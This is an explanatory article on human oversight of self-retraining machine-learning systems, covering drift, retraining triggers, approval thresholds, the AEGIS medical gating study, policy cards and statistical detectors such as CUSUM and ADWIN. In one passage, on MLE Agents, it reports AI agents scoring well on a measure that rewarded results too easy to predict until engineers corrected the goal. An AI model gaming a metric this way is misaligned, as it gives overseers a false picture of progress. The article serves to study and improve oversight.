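# Human oversight of AI systems that monitor and retrain themselves

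## How a self-retraining system works and where people come in

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Once the model is in use, conditions move away from those examples as customers change their habits, sensors age and criminals try new tricks. The model's accuracy usually falls, and the common remedy is to retrain it on newer data. Many organisations have handed parts of this work to software, which measures the deployed model's inputs and results, trains a replacement when the measurements shift, tests the replacement and puts it into use. This cycle is called the retraining loop. Engineers treat it as part of MLOps (machine learning operations), the practice of deploying and maintaining such models.

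People can take part at several points in the process, or at none. They may receive a warning when a measurement crosses a set limit or is about to. They may have to approve the new model before it goes into use. Or they may find out about the change from a log the next morning. The choice matters because a retrained model can behave differently from its predecessor, and an automatic release can deliver it to every customer within hours.

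### One cycle of a card-fraud model

Card fraud detection is a useful example because researchers with access to working systems have described them in detail. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system with five layers of control, based on the one their industrial partner used. First, the terminal checks the PIN and the balance. Blocking rules, written by investigators, then refuse plainly fraudulent requests. The remaining payments go through and are checked further. Hand-written scoring rules rate each payment (a purchase less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95), and a trained model computes the probability of fraud. The riskiest payments go to the investigators, the only human layer, who phone the cardholder and block the card if the fraud is real.

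The correct answers arrive much later than the predictions. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) put the time available for a check during payment at about 100 milliseconds. In the live system they measured, 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

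These correct answers, which engineers call labels, reach the retraining loop by two routes. Investigators' verdicts come quickly, but they are few and mostly concern cards that the rules or the model had already flagged. The great majority of labels come later and depend on whether the cardholder disputes the payment. After a waiting period, for example a month, the operator counts every undisputed payment as genuine and adds it to the next model's training data. Any fraud that nobody noticed is therefore labelled as a genuine payment.

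Monitoring has the same blind spot. Drift detectors are statistical tests that flag a change in the data or in a model's errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that widely used detectors compute their statistics only over the verified cases. A steady error rate may therefore describe last month's payments, or only the payments that somebody chose to check.

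Fraud is still one of the easier cases. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that card issuers set a deadline for disputes, so the wait for labels is limited. A system that ranks job applicants or summarises letters may never receive correct answers. What follows applies to such a system only as far as its operators can find a decent substitute for them.

Suppose the issuer's figures now show the model getting worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe the rest of the cycle in enough detail to follow it step by step. Their design is a general one, but it fits the fraud model well. Retraining starts only if three conditions hold together:

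- a drift detector has fired;
- labels have arrived for at least 70% of the cases in the training window;
- the current model, the one now in use, has lost at least a set amount of accuracy compared with its level before the change.

If the detector has fired, enough labels are available, and the loss is large enough, the software trains a candidate, the model proposed as a replacement. If the detector has fired but labels are scarce or the loss is small, the software issues an alert and keeps the current model running.

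The candidate then faces an acceptance test with criteria fixed beforehand. It first handles a fifth of the traffic. If it does not fall behind the current model by more than a set margin, it handles all of the traffic for a while, and the old model stays in reserve and scores the same cases for comparison. Software engineers call this staged exposure a canary release. The system returns to the earlier version (a rollback) if the candidate falls too far behind or does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data have a sustained fault. After a data fault, the software also blocks retraining until the data have been clean for a while or a time limit runs out. A candidate that passes both stages becomes the current model only if there is a minimum amount of evidence that it is better.

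Late labels delay the cycle three times, once before training and once in each of the two test stages. At the default settings of Sadeghian and colleagues, a full cycle lasts about 6,390 cases, of which the test stages use 3,700. A card issuer that waits ten days for labels would spend a month of each cycle just waiting. Yet the system of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrains its model once a day. An issuer on that schedule cannot give each candidate a full trial on live, labelled payments before the next candidate is ready. It has to test on older payments or rely on the small, unrepresentative sample that its investigators have checked.

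### Drift, covariate shift and concept drift

Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model receives. During the December shopping season, for example, purchase amounts rise, people shop at different hours, and fraud changes with them. Two narrower terms are more useful for deciding what to do.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If X is the features of a payment and Y is whether it is fraud, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. When the summer holidays begin, for example, more payments come from abroad, but a foreign hotel bill of a given size is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in May. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measured shifts of this kind in Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015.

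Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, fraudsters discover that small purchases at online grocers attract no attention and start testing stolen cards there. Payments that used to reliably indicate an honest customer are now likely to be fraudulent, so the model's rule is wrong, however well it learned the old pattern. Concept drift is common in fraud because fraudsters adapt on purpose.

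Covariate shift shows up in the inputs at once, but concept drift may not show up until the labels arrive. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a web shop that predicts which customers will leave. When an advertising campaign brings in young customers, the inputs change but the model remains valid. When a competitor's campaign lures young customers away, the inputs also change, but the model is now wrong. Software that monitors only the inputs cannot tell these events apart, but a person who has read about the competitor's campaign in the trade press might.

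Faulty data can also look like drift. If a software update makes a merchant report amounts in cents instead of euros, the inputs jump and errors rise, even though customers and criminals haven't changed. Sadeghian and colleagues consider it an error to adapt to such data, which is their main reason for giving rollback its own trigger.

### Scheduled, triggered and continuous updating

An operator can choose between three ways of timing when the model learns from new data. Scheduled retraining happens at fixed times, as in the daily run of the fraud system. Triggered retraining happens when a measurement crosses a limit. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes this for demand forecasts on a digital platform, partly because the engineers who would otherwise supervise retraining are scarce and expensive. Nobody knows in advance when that retraining will happen. Continuous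 updating adjusts the model slightly after every new labelled example, or every few, and never retrains it from scratch.

In tests on models that predict equipment and system failures, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that triggering retraining only when drift was detected lowered energy use over time. But how well a trigger works depends on its setting. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls both fixed schedules and fixed drift limits brittle, because a setting that suits one period triggers retraining too often or too seldom in the next.

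The important distinction for human oversight is whether retraining produces a separate candidate model that somebody can test, compare with the current model and reject. Scheduled and triggered retraining both do, but continuous updating does so only if the operator deliberately saves versions. Sadeghian and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that adapt inside the learning algorithm, which cannot detect and reverse an update that made the model worse.

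### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's place in an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With people out of the loop, nobody is involved while the system runs.

*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a recent example of a human on the loop in recommendation systems. AI agents launch and evaluate candidate models continuously, without waiting for anyone, and engineers occasionally steer them through notes that the agents read. For instance, after eight failed attempts in a row at tuning the training algorithm, the engineers redirected an agent to the model's design. They also corrected the goal after discovering that the agents were scoring well on a measure that rewarded results too easy to predict. Neither intervention paused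 the loop.

The three phrases work badly as labels for a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a more detailed description that engineers and psychologists still use. They divided a system's work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and argued that a designer can set the level of automation for each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. An older and better-known scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, has a single range from human control to machine control, so more automation on it always means less human control.

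Applied to the card issuer, the four functions give different answers for a single payment and for the model that judges it:

| Function | A single payment | The fraud model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Mixed: software collects disputes, investigators phone cardholders |
| Analysing it | Automatic scoring | Automatic drift detectors and accuracy figures |
| Deciding | Automatic for clear cases, investigators for the riskiest | Automatic tests, or an engineer who must approve the candidate |
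| Acting | The terminal refuses the payment; an investigator blocks the card | Usually automatic release and rollback |

Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision. No person can approve a payment within 100 milliseconds, but a person can easily approve a model that changes once a day or once a month. Speed is a good reason to leave people out of payment decisions, but not out of model releases.

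People may also have to supply the evidence that justifies automating decisions they used to make. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers a bank that approves payments below one score, blocks those above another and sends the rest to analysts. Deng argues that a score ranks payments but does not by itself justify letting software act on the ranking. The bank also needs recent evidence from random checks, and where that evidence is thin, the payments stay with the analysts. It must also make an assumption about how fast fraud is changing. Deng proves that without one, the same records could fit an automated action that is always right today or one that is always wrong.

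In simulated audits on three financial datasets, assuming no drift, Deng's procedure automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of decisions. Analysts still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, which is more than the share left unautomated, because they also checked a random sample of the automated decisions.

### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

A retraining loop can contain three kinds of boundary, which are thresholds fixed in advance with a stated consequence for crossing them. Crossing one warns people, crossing another starts retraining, and a change that crosses the third needs a person's approval.

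Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of the payments the issuer's investigators check normally turn out to be fraud. If that share falls to 35%, the software warns the team. If it falls to 30% and enough labels have arrived, the software starts training a candidate model. The approval threshold applies to the candidate rather than the current model. If the candidate would refuse more than one in a hundred of the payments that the current model lets through, a named manager must sign off before it is released. Passing the decision to that manager is called an escalation. The separate score cut-offs sort payments into approved, reviewed and blocked, and do not change the model.

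A team that receives a warning at 35% controls what happens next only if the software waits for its answer, though the team may believe it has control either way. The start of retraining needs little protection, because training a candidate model only uses computing time. The candidate cannot refuse anyone's payment until it begins to handle live traffic, so an approval threshold is useful at that step.

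The design of Sadeghian and colleagues has separate triggers for alerts and for retraining, but no approval threshold, so a candidate that passes its tests goes into service automatically. The alerts fire mainly when the software detects a possible problem but is not allowed to retrain. An operator who relied on alerts alone would therefore hear much more about the times the model stayed the same than about the times it changed.

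### How common full automation is

Most of the evidence suggests that complete automation is the exception. Leest and colleagues summarise two interview studies of machine-learning engineers, by Shankar and colleagues and by Shergadwala and colleagues. In both, on-call engineers detected and repaired concept drift, often in models that other teams had built and that they knew little about. Automatic detection and repair was not a main tool.

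*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found that automated, customisable monitoring is scarce. Nearly half described monitoring that doesn't need correct answers, which is practical but exposes the operator to the web shop's problem. Only one publication tracked how often a model is retrained or rolled back.

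Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, drew on workshops and interviews in a Swedish consortium that includes Volvo, the national tax agency and a university hospital. They use a five-step scale from Microsoft. At the bottom step, people run scripts by hand. At the middle step, training is automatic but people still release the models. Release is automatic at the next step, and continuous automatic retraining comes only at the top. The researchers write that building the whole process at the outset is rarely feasible or advisable.

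Interviews, a literature review and one consortium's experience cannot establish what percentage of loops run without a person's approval. These sources also lag behind practice. The interviews date from before 2024, when agents like those in *MLE Agents* were not yet running experiments on production models, and the percentage has probably grown since.

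## The boundaries a system is told to stay within

Crossing a boundary can have mild or drastic consequences. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to software that reads tissue samples, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with responses ranging from opening an investigation to suspending the software. Operators need boundaries on several measurements, because every measurement misses some kinds of failure.

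In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe software that decides whether a retrained medical model may replace the current one. They tested it on two tasks, including predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from intensive-care records, and published the figures for every retraining.

### Limits on inputs, results and confidence

The quickest boundary to check is one on the input distribution. Software keeps a sample of the data the model learned from and compares each new batch with it. AEGIS compares 34 features of the patient records, one at a time, and its drift score is the share whose distribution has changed significantly. The comparison needs no correct answers, so it can run as soon as enough cases have arrived. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved,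 gave frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200. But *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that a large comparison window can miss a rapid change, while a small one can miss a gradual change.

Input checks miss concept drift. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a detector that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. The detector detected covariate shift within 1,000 cases but missed every change of concept in two standard test streams. Checking features one at a time also misses changes in how features combine, as Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, heart rate and blood pressure may each stay within their usual range while their combinations become unusual.

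A limit on measured performance is closer to what people care about, but it can't be checked until labels arrive, and its usefulness depends heavily on which measure the operator picks. In the last sepsis retraining, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training data. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model finds, fell from 0.824 to 0.428. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones across all cut-offs, fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so an operator who monitored AUC alone would have seen almost no change. For this reason, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns against relying on ranking measures and recommends also tracking results at the cut-off that clinicians use, split by scanner or device type.

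*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, warns that averages can also hide a model's decline for a small group of people. Calculating the same measure separately by age, sex or site can reveal this, but the evidence then builds up more slowly. If sepsis is as common among AEGIS's 4,067 test patients as in its first training data (8.8%), about 360 of them have it. Three equal age groups would have about 120 cases each, and a sensitivity of 0.72 measured on 120 cases is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Afdideh and colleagues found sensitivity gaps of up to 0.12 between age groups or sexes, and these crossed none of their fairness limits, although a loss of more than 0.015 for patients as a whole was enough to call in a clinician.

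The model's confidence is available immediately with each prediction. An operator can send every low-confidence case to a person, or use the average confidence to estimate accuracy before any labels arrive. If a model's probabilities are accurate and its average confidence is 90%, about 90% of its answers should be right. *FMMO* (2026), a proposed monitoring framework, notes that such estimates are weak because they rely on the model's own scores instead of true labels. After concept drift, a model can give wrong answers with high confidence, as the fraud model would for the small purchases at online grocers.

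The operator can check whether the probabilities are still accurate (of all payments rated at a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to be fraud), but this again requires labels. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method for checking this continuously. The method raises an alarm whether the probabilities become more or less accurate, and it may miss a brief disturbance.

### Limits on actions and on changes to the system itself

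Limits on actions need no labels, and software can apply them before an action is taken. They therefore suit AI agents whose work has no single correct answer. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard format for these limits, a machine-readable file that accompanies a deployed agent. Each rule in the file specifies an actor, an action, the thing acted on and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation to a person.

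One of Mavračić's examples is an agent that makes payments for a British bank's customers. It may pay up to £2,000 without asking for approval if the customer has passed the identity checks and has paid this recipient before, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is sufficiently trusted, and nothing matches a sanctions list. It must escalate a payment if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if the payment is £1,000 or more to a new recipient. It must refuse if the customer fails an identity check or there is a sanctions match. Because the card is a text file with version numbers, auditors can see what changed between two versions, and the release software can block the deployment of an agent whose card is incomplete.

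Writing such rules without gaps is hard. None of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints covers a £500 payment to a new recipient. The payment fails the conditions for approval, but it is too small for escalation and gives no ground for refusal, so the outcome depends on another rule or on the software's default. A second example is an assistant that sorts patients by urgency. A 70-year-old with chest pain can satisfy both the rule for routine handling and the rule for escalation, so the software also needs an order of precedence. Mavračić's validator checks format, dates and consistency between sections, and would catch neither problem.

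Some action limits also depend on a model's output. The limit of 0.70 applies to a model's risk score, so retraining the model may change which payments exceed it, even if nobody has changed the card. New equipment can have the same effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial in which a change in the type of mammography machine doubled the share of women the AI would have called back. The researchers concluded that it is unsafe to assume one threshold will work at every site.

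Operating conditions limit where, when and with how much freedom a system may act. Mavračić's patient-sorting card, for instance, contains an exception for remote clinics that expires after 12 hours and needs two people's approval. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, describe a system's freedom along six dimensions:

- the range of actions open to it;
- its authority to commit to them;
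- the speed at which it acts;
- the arrangements for overriding it;
- the degree to which one action constrains later ones;
- the tightness of its other limits.

One proposal is to reduce this freedom in steps. Crossing a hard limit shrinks the set of permitted actions, repeated crossings put the system on a cautious fallback policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. The proposal is conceptual, and it leaves open how well the steps would work in a live system. It would also miss any danger for which nobody has defined a signal.

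The remaining kind of boundary covers the changes a system may make to itself. A hospital might permit retraining on data from new patients in the same wards but forbid adding a new type of input or using the system on children. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can have a list of permitted changes authorised in advance as a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sorts changes by features such as their goal, their persistence and how much of the model's structure they affect, and matches these features to the parts of a PCCP.

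Anyone can check before release whether a change is on the list, but the list doesn't show what the change will do. Routine retraining on data from new patients may be within scope and still produce a model that misses more cases. The system must also be unable to change the list or the other limits, because a limit doesn't constrain software that can loosen it after crossing it. Mavračić gives every policy card a section on who must approve changes to the card.

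### Where the numbers come from

In a hazard analysis, the maker lists the ways the system could hurt someone, estimates how severe and how likely each one is, and sets the limit where the risk stops being acceptable. The usual standard for medical devices is ISO 14971. AEGIS's minimum sensitivity, 0.65, is instead roughly what published reviews report for the early warning scores that hospitals already use, so a model below it would be worse than existing practice. Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and say that a real product would need a full hazard analysis.

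When somebody can put a price on errors, those costs give a more exact answer. Suppose a missed fraud costs the card issuer M and a needless check costs C. If the probability of fraud is p, checking a payment is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p > C / (C + M). With invented costs of €95 for a missed fraud and €5 for a needless check, the issuer should check every payment with a fraud risk above 5%.

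This calculation assumes accurate probabilities and enough staff to make all the checks. Often there are too few staff, so the number of alarms they can handle sets the limit. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* takes that approach for alarms about deteriorating hospital patients. The study measured how well the cut-off separated patients but did not test whether using it improved their outcomes.

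To set a drift limit, operators usually record a measurement during a stable period and place the limit somewhat outside its normal range. Afdideh and colleagues say they derived their drift limits of 0.30 and 0.90 this way, from the first six rounds of the sepsis experiment. But the drift score was exactly zero in all six rounds, which is consistent with any limit above zero and gives no reason to choose 0.30 over 0.10.

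### Fixed and moving references

An absolute floor stays the same whatever the model achieved before. A relative limit compares the model with a reference, such as its own accuracy on the day of approval. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts American guidance on AI risk for Canada, sets two relative limits. If accuracy drops by more than 3%, the software notifies the system's owner, and if it drops by more than 5%, the matter goes to a governance committee. An operator needs both types of limit, because a floor of 0.65 would not flag a fall in sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.66, and a relative limit would not flag a model that was poor from the start and never got worse.

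If the operator replaces the reference for a relative limit at every retraining, each comparison covers only the latest step, and small losses add up without crossing the limit. AEGIS's second task, outlining brain tumours on MRI scans, shows the size of the effect. The seventh retrained model had a Dice score of 0.742, where 1 means its outline matches the experts' exactly. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698.

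Suppose the limit tolerates a loss of 0.019. Compared with a fixed reference of 0.742, only the model that scored 0.723 passes. If the reference moves to each newly approved model, all five pass, because no single step loses more than 0.019. The total loss is 0.044, more than twice the tolerance. (Afdideh and colleagues calculated this as a what-if. In their main experiment this task allowed no loss at all, and AEGIS rejected all five.)

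References for input data can move too. In the workflow of *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), the software responds to drift by retraining the model and replacing the oldest part of the reference data with the new batch. This helps when, for example, a hospital buys new scanners and retrains its model on their images. With a fixed reference, the software would keep detecting a change that the model has already learned. But a moving reference no longer shows how much the data have changed since the start. Keeping both is easy, and AEGIS does this for performance by permanently storing the first approved model's results and also keeping those of the latest fully approved one.

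### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

AEGIS tests every sepsis candidate on the same 4,067 patients, whose records it never uses for training. Each new batch of patients serves as a check for drift and also joins the training data. The software then works down a list and stops at the first decision that applies:

1. It rejects the candidate if sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. It sends the candidate to clinical review, where people must validate it, if sensitivity is below 0.66, if the model correctly clears fewer than 60% of patients without sepsis, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the fixed reference of 0.723.
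3. It approves the candidate conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or if a fairness or explainability score gives cause for concern.
4. Otherwise it approves the candidate.

A separate alarm covers the model already in use. It sounds if the model's sensitivity on the new batch is below 0.65, if that sensitivity is lower than on the fixed test patients by more than a set tolerance (0.02 to 0.03), or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

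These rules leave an odd gap. Approval is conditional if 40% of the features have shifted, but unconditional, with no drift alarm, if 80% have shifted and performance holds up. Afdideh and colleagues left the gap between 70% and 90% on purpose, to stop the system from flipping between conditional approval and alarm. Extending conditional approval up to 90% would be safer.

In the initial round and the five that followed, the data came from one hospital and AEGIS approved every candidate. Afdideh and colleagues designed the later rounds to produce particular outcomes. Four of them show how the boundaries work together:

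| Iteration | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approval | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and diagnoses | 0.428 | 1.000 | Rejection | Yes |

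In iteration 6 the candidate found more sepsis cases than any before it, and only the input check held it back from full approval.

Iteration 7 shows the value of the fixed reference. The candidate's sensitivity of 0.702 was well above the floor, and the new data were clean, so a system with only a floor and a drift check would have approved it. AEGIS sent it to clinical review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the reference. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the drop to the second hospital's patients, whose data had been added to the training set one round earlier.

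The other figures suggest a less serious problem. AUC was 0.922 in both rounds, and while sensitivity fell, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared rose from 0.881 to 0.950. The model ranked patients as well as before, but its cut-off, which the software recalculates at each retraining, had become stricter. A reviewer could probably have corrected the cut-off without retraining the model. The decision was also close. On the earlier estimate of 360 sepsis cases, 0.021 amounts to seven or eight patients, and when the researchers resampled the test patients 1,000 times, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision.

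Iteration 8 is harder to defend. The candidate's sensitivity was 0.697, which is 0.026 below the reference and lower than that of the model that had just gone to review. Under the listed rules, it should have gone to review too. Afdideh and colleagues explain the difference only in passing. The alarm component includes what they call a gold-standard deferral, which in effect suspended the comparison with the reference while the alarm was sounding. Without it, AEGIS would have chosen clinical review.

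They argue that the two signals concern separate questions, and that the alarm means the current model is at risk, which makes it more urgent to release an acceptable successor. Separate signals are a good idea, because a single scale from approval to rejection cannot show a problem with the model in use. But the alarm is a reason to replace the current model only if the candidate better handles whatever triggered it, and the candidate was approved on a fixed set of ordinary test patients. The distorted records made up less than 0.5% of the candidate's training data, so it had little chance to learn from them. On ordinary patients, the candidate was clearly worse than the last fully approved model, which had a sensitivity of 0.753.

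The approval also lowered the alarm's moving reference from 0.753 to 0.697, so the next alarm for declining sensitivity would come later. A person should have made this decision. If the strange values came from a broken data feed, the right response was to repair the feed and leave the model alone.

In iteration 10 the rejection was clearly correct, and the alarm showed that the current model was also failing on the same data. Rolling back to that model would not have helped, so the hospital would have needed a fallback that did not use the model. Another weakness is that the experiment adds every batch to the training data whether or not the candidate is accepted, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have remained there for the next candidate to learn from.

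### The drift check on two real hospitals

Afdideh and colleagues designed these rounds to trigger the decisions, so the rounds show that the rules work as written but not that they would catch an unplanned change. In a separate test that comes closer to showing whether the rules would catch such a change, they drew 100 batches of patients from the first hospital and 100 from the second, at each of several batch sizes, and calculated the drift score against a reference sample from the first. With 25 patients per batch, the score separated the hospitals fairly well (an AUC of 0.82), and with 100 or more it separated them perfectly.

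The limit of 0.30 performed much worse than the score. It flagged none of the second hospital's batches of 100 patients, 11% of its batches of 200 and all of its batches of 500. An intensive care unit that admits five patients a day would need more than three months to collect 500. In batches of 100, the average score was 0.153 for the second hospital and 0.001 for the first, so a lower limit would have given a usable answer in about three weeks. The limit of 0.90 flagged no batches, even those of 1,000 patients. Moving a model to a different hospital would therefore not set off the drift alarm, although the model's accuracy there might.

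None of the 100 batches from the first hospital crossed either limit, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test also involved only one pair of hospitals and a table of numerical features. Other sites would have to repeat it with their own data, and a system that reads free text would need a different way to measure drift.

The drift score measures only covariate shift. If doctors began to treat infections earlier, so that the same vital signs led to sepsis less often, the score could stay at zero. The alarm rules for the current model's sensitivity might detect some such changes, but only after clinicians had determined which of the new patients had sepsis.

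## How measurements become warnings

Measurements of a deployed model vary from day to day even when nothing important has changed. Software that turns them into warnings can therefore raise a false alarm when there is no relevant change, or fail to warn when there is one. Most detectors eventually catch a change that lasts, so the second error is usually a delay. Engineers describe a detector by the average number of measurements between false alarms and the average number it needs to detect a change of a given size. Raising the limit for triggering a warning makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

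### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories dealt with the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems long before machine learning. An operator using a control chart records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a measurement during a stable period, then issues a warning whenever a new value falls outside μ ± 3σ. If the values are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside this range by chance, which causes a false alarm once every 370 measurements on average.

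The chart tests each value separately, which works well for large, sudden changes. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it takes an average of 2 measurements to detect a shift of 3σ, but 44 to detect a shift of 1σ. With one measurement a day, detecting the smaller shift would take about six weeks on average.

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. The software converts each value x to z = (x − μ)/σ and updates a running total S:

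Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart warns when its running total S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k at each step pulls the total back towards zero while nothing has changed, and the floor at zero prevents a long run of low values from masking a later rise. A second, mirror-image total detects falls. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator most wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of 1σ.

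In the textbook's example, 15 values have a standard deviation of 5 and a mean that rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth value. All of them stay within the control chart's range of 35 to 65. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the cumulative total rises at each step from 0.14 at the seventh value to 5.91 at the twelfth, where it exceeds h and triggers a warning. With these settings, false alarms are on average 465 measurements apart and a shift of 1σ takes about 10 measurements to detect, so the test gives fewer false alarms than the control chart and detects this shift sooner. It is slightly slower to detect a shift of 3σ (2.6 measurements against 2.0), and operators often use both methods together.

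### ADWIN

A cumulative sum requires a known normal level and a decision about which size of shift matters. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a detector, ADWIN, that works without either. Operators often apply it to a model's errors, recording 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one as labels arrive. It then works as follows:

1. It adds the newest value to a window of recent values.
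2. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compares the two averages. It repeats this for many split points.
3. If the averages differ by more than ε at any split, it signals drift, drops the oldest values and checks again.
4. If they don't, it keeps all the values, so the window grows while the data are stable.

In the basic version, the limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

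The operator chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each step. The limit shrinks as both parts of the window gain cases, so ADWIN can detect a large change from few cases but needs many to detect a small one.

Suppose a model's error rate was 10% over 10,000 verified cases and then rises to 20%. With δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 730 cases after the change. With δ = 0.002, it requires about 920, so a guarantee 25 times stricter requires about 190 more cases. A refinement that uses the variance of the data needs fewer. But the guarantee applies to each step separately, so δ = 0.002 would permit one false alarm every 500 cases on average. The formula is conservative and real false alarms are much rarer, but an operator who needs a particular interval between them has to measure it on stable data. ADWIN also signals when the error rate falls, which doesn't require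 an urgent warning.

### Many tests and rare harm

The intervals so far are for a single measurement. Suppose software tests 200 features every day at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone sets off each test one day in a hundred. It will produce 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

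The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.005% per feature, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1% a day. The stricter level makes each test less sensitive, so the software needs about 1.9 times as much data as before to detect a shift in one feature's average with 90% reliability.

Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the chance of error above the intended rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The error rate kept to 10% when they checked the bound once. When they recalculated it as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

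The population stability index gives more false alarms when batches are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested the index at its usual limit of 0.2 on 30 simulated days without drift. The index gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. It compares the shares of cases in a set of bins, and with ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.18. A low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector, however. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never gave a false alarm but missed nearly every shift that the experiment introduced.

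Even a good detector is usually wrong when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose harmful change occurs on 1% of days, and a detector catches 90% of those days and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 1,000 days it will warn correctly on 9 of the 10 harmful days and falsely on about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 58 or 59 warnings, about 15%, are right. In general, if p is the share of harmful days, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct warnings is

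s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of warnings that are right only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 48%. Another option is to follow each warning with a different check, such as labelling a random sample of the affected cases. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 77% of the warnings that pass both are right, though the pair misses 19% of harmful days instead of 10%. The gain is much smaller if both checks rely on the same faulty data feed, because they will fail together.

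A day without a warning from the same detector is far more informative, since only about one such day in 940 is harmful. But the people who answer the warnings see more than five false ones for each real one, and may stop reading them carefully.

### A warning budget

An operator can calculate how many false alarms are tolerable from the time people have to investigate them. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has ten hours a week for warnings, reserves three for real problems, and needs two hours to investigate each false alarm. It has time to investigate 3.5 false alarms a week. Daily checks on 200 features produce 1,400 measurements a week, so false alarms for each feature must be at least 1,400 / 3.5 = 400 days apart on average.

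The statistical software company SAS publishes the average intervals between warnings for cumulative-sum tests. For this team, the table below uses the SAS figures for tests with k = 0.5 that warn of both rises and falls.

| Limit h | Days between false alarms, per feature | False alarms a week, 200 features | Hours a week spent on them | Days to detect a 1σ shift | Days to detect a 0.5σ shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
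| 3 | 59 | 23.8 | 48 | 6.4 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 168 | 8.3 | 17 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 465 | 3.0 | 6 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 1.1 | 2 | 12.4 | 51.3 |

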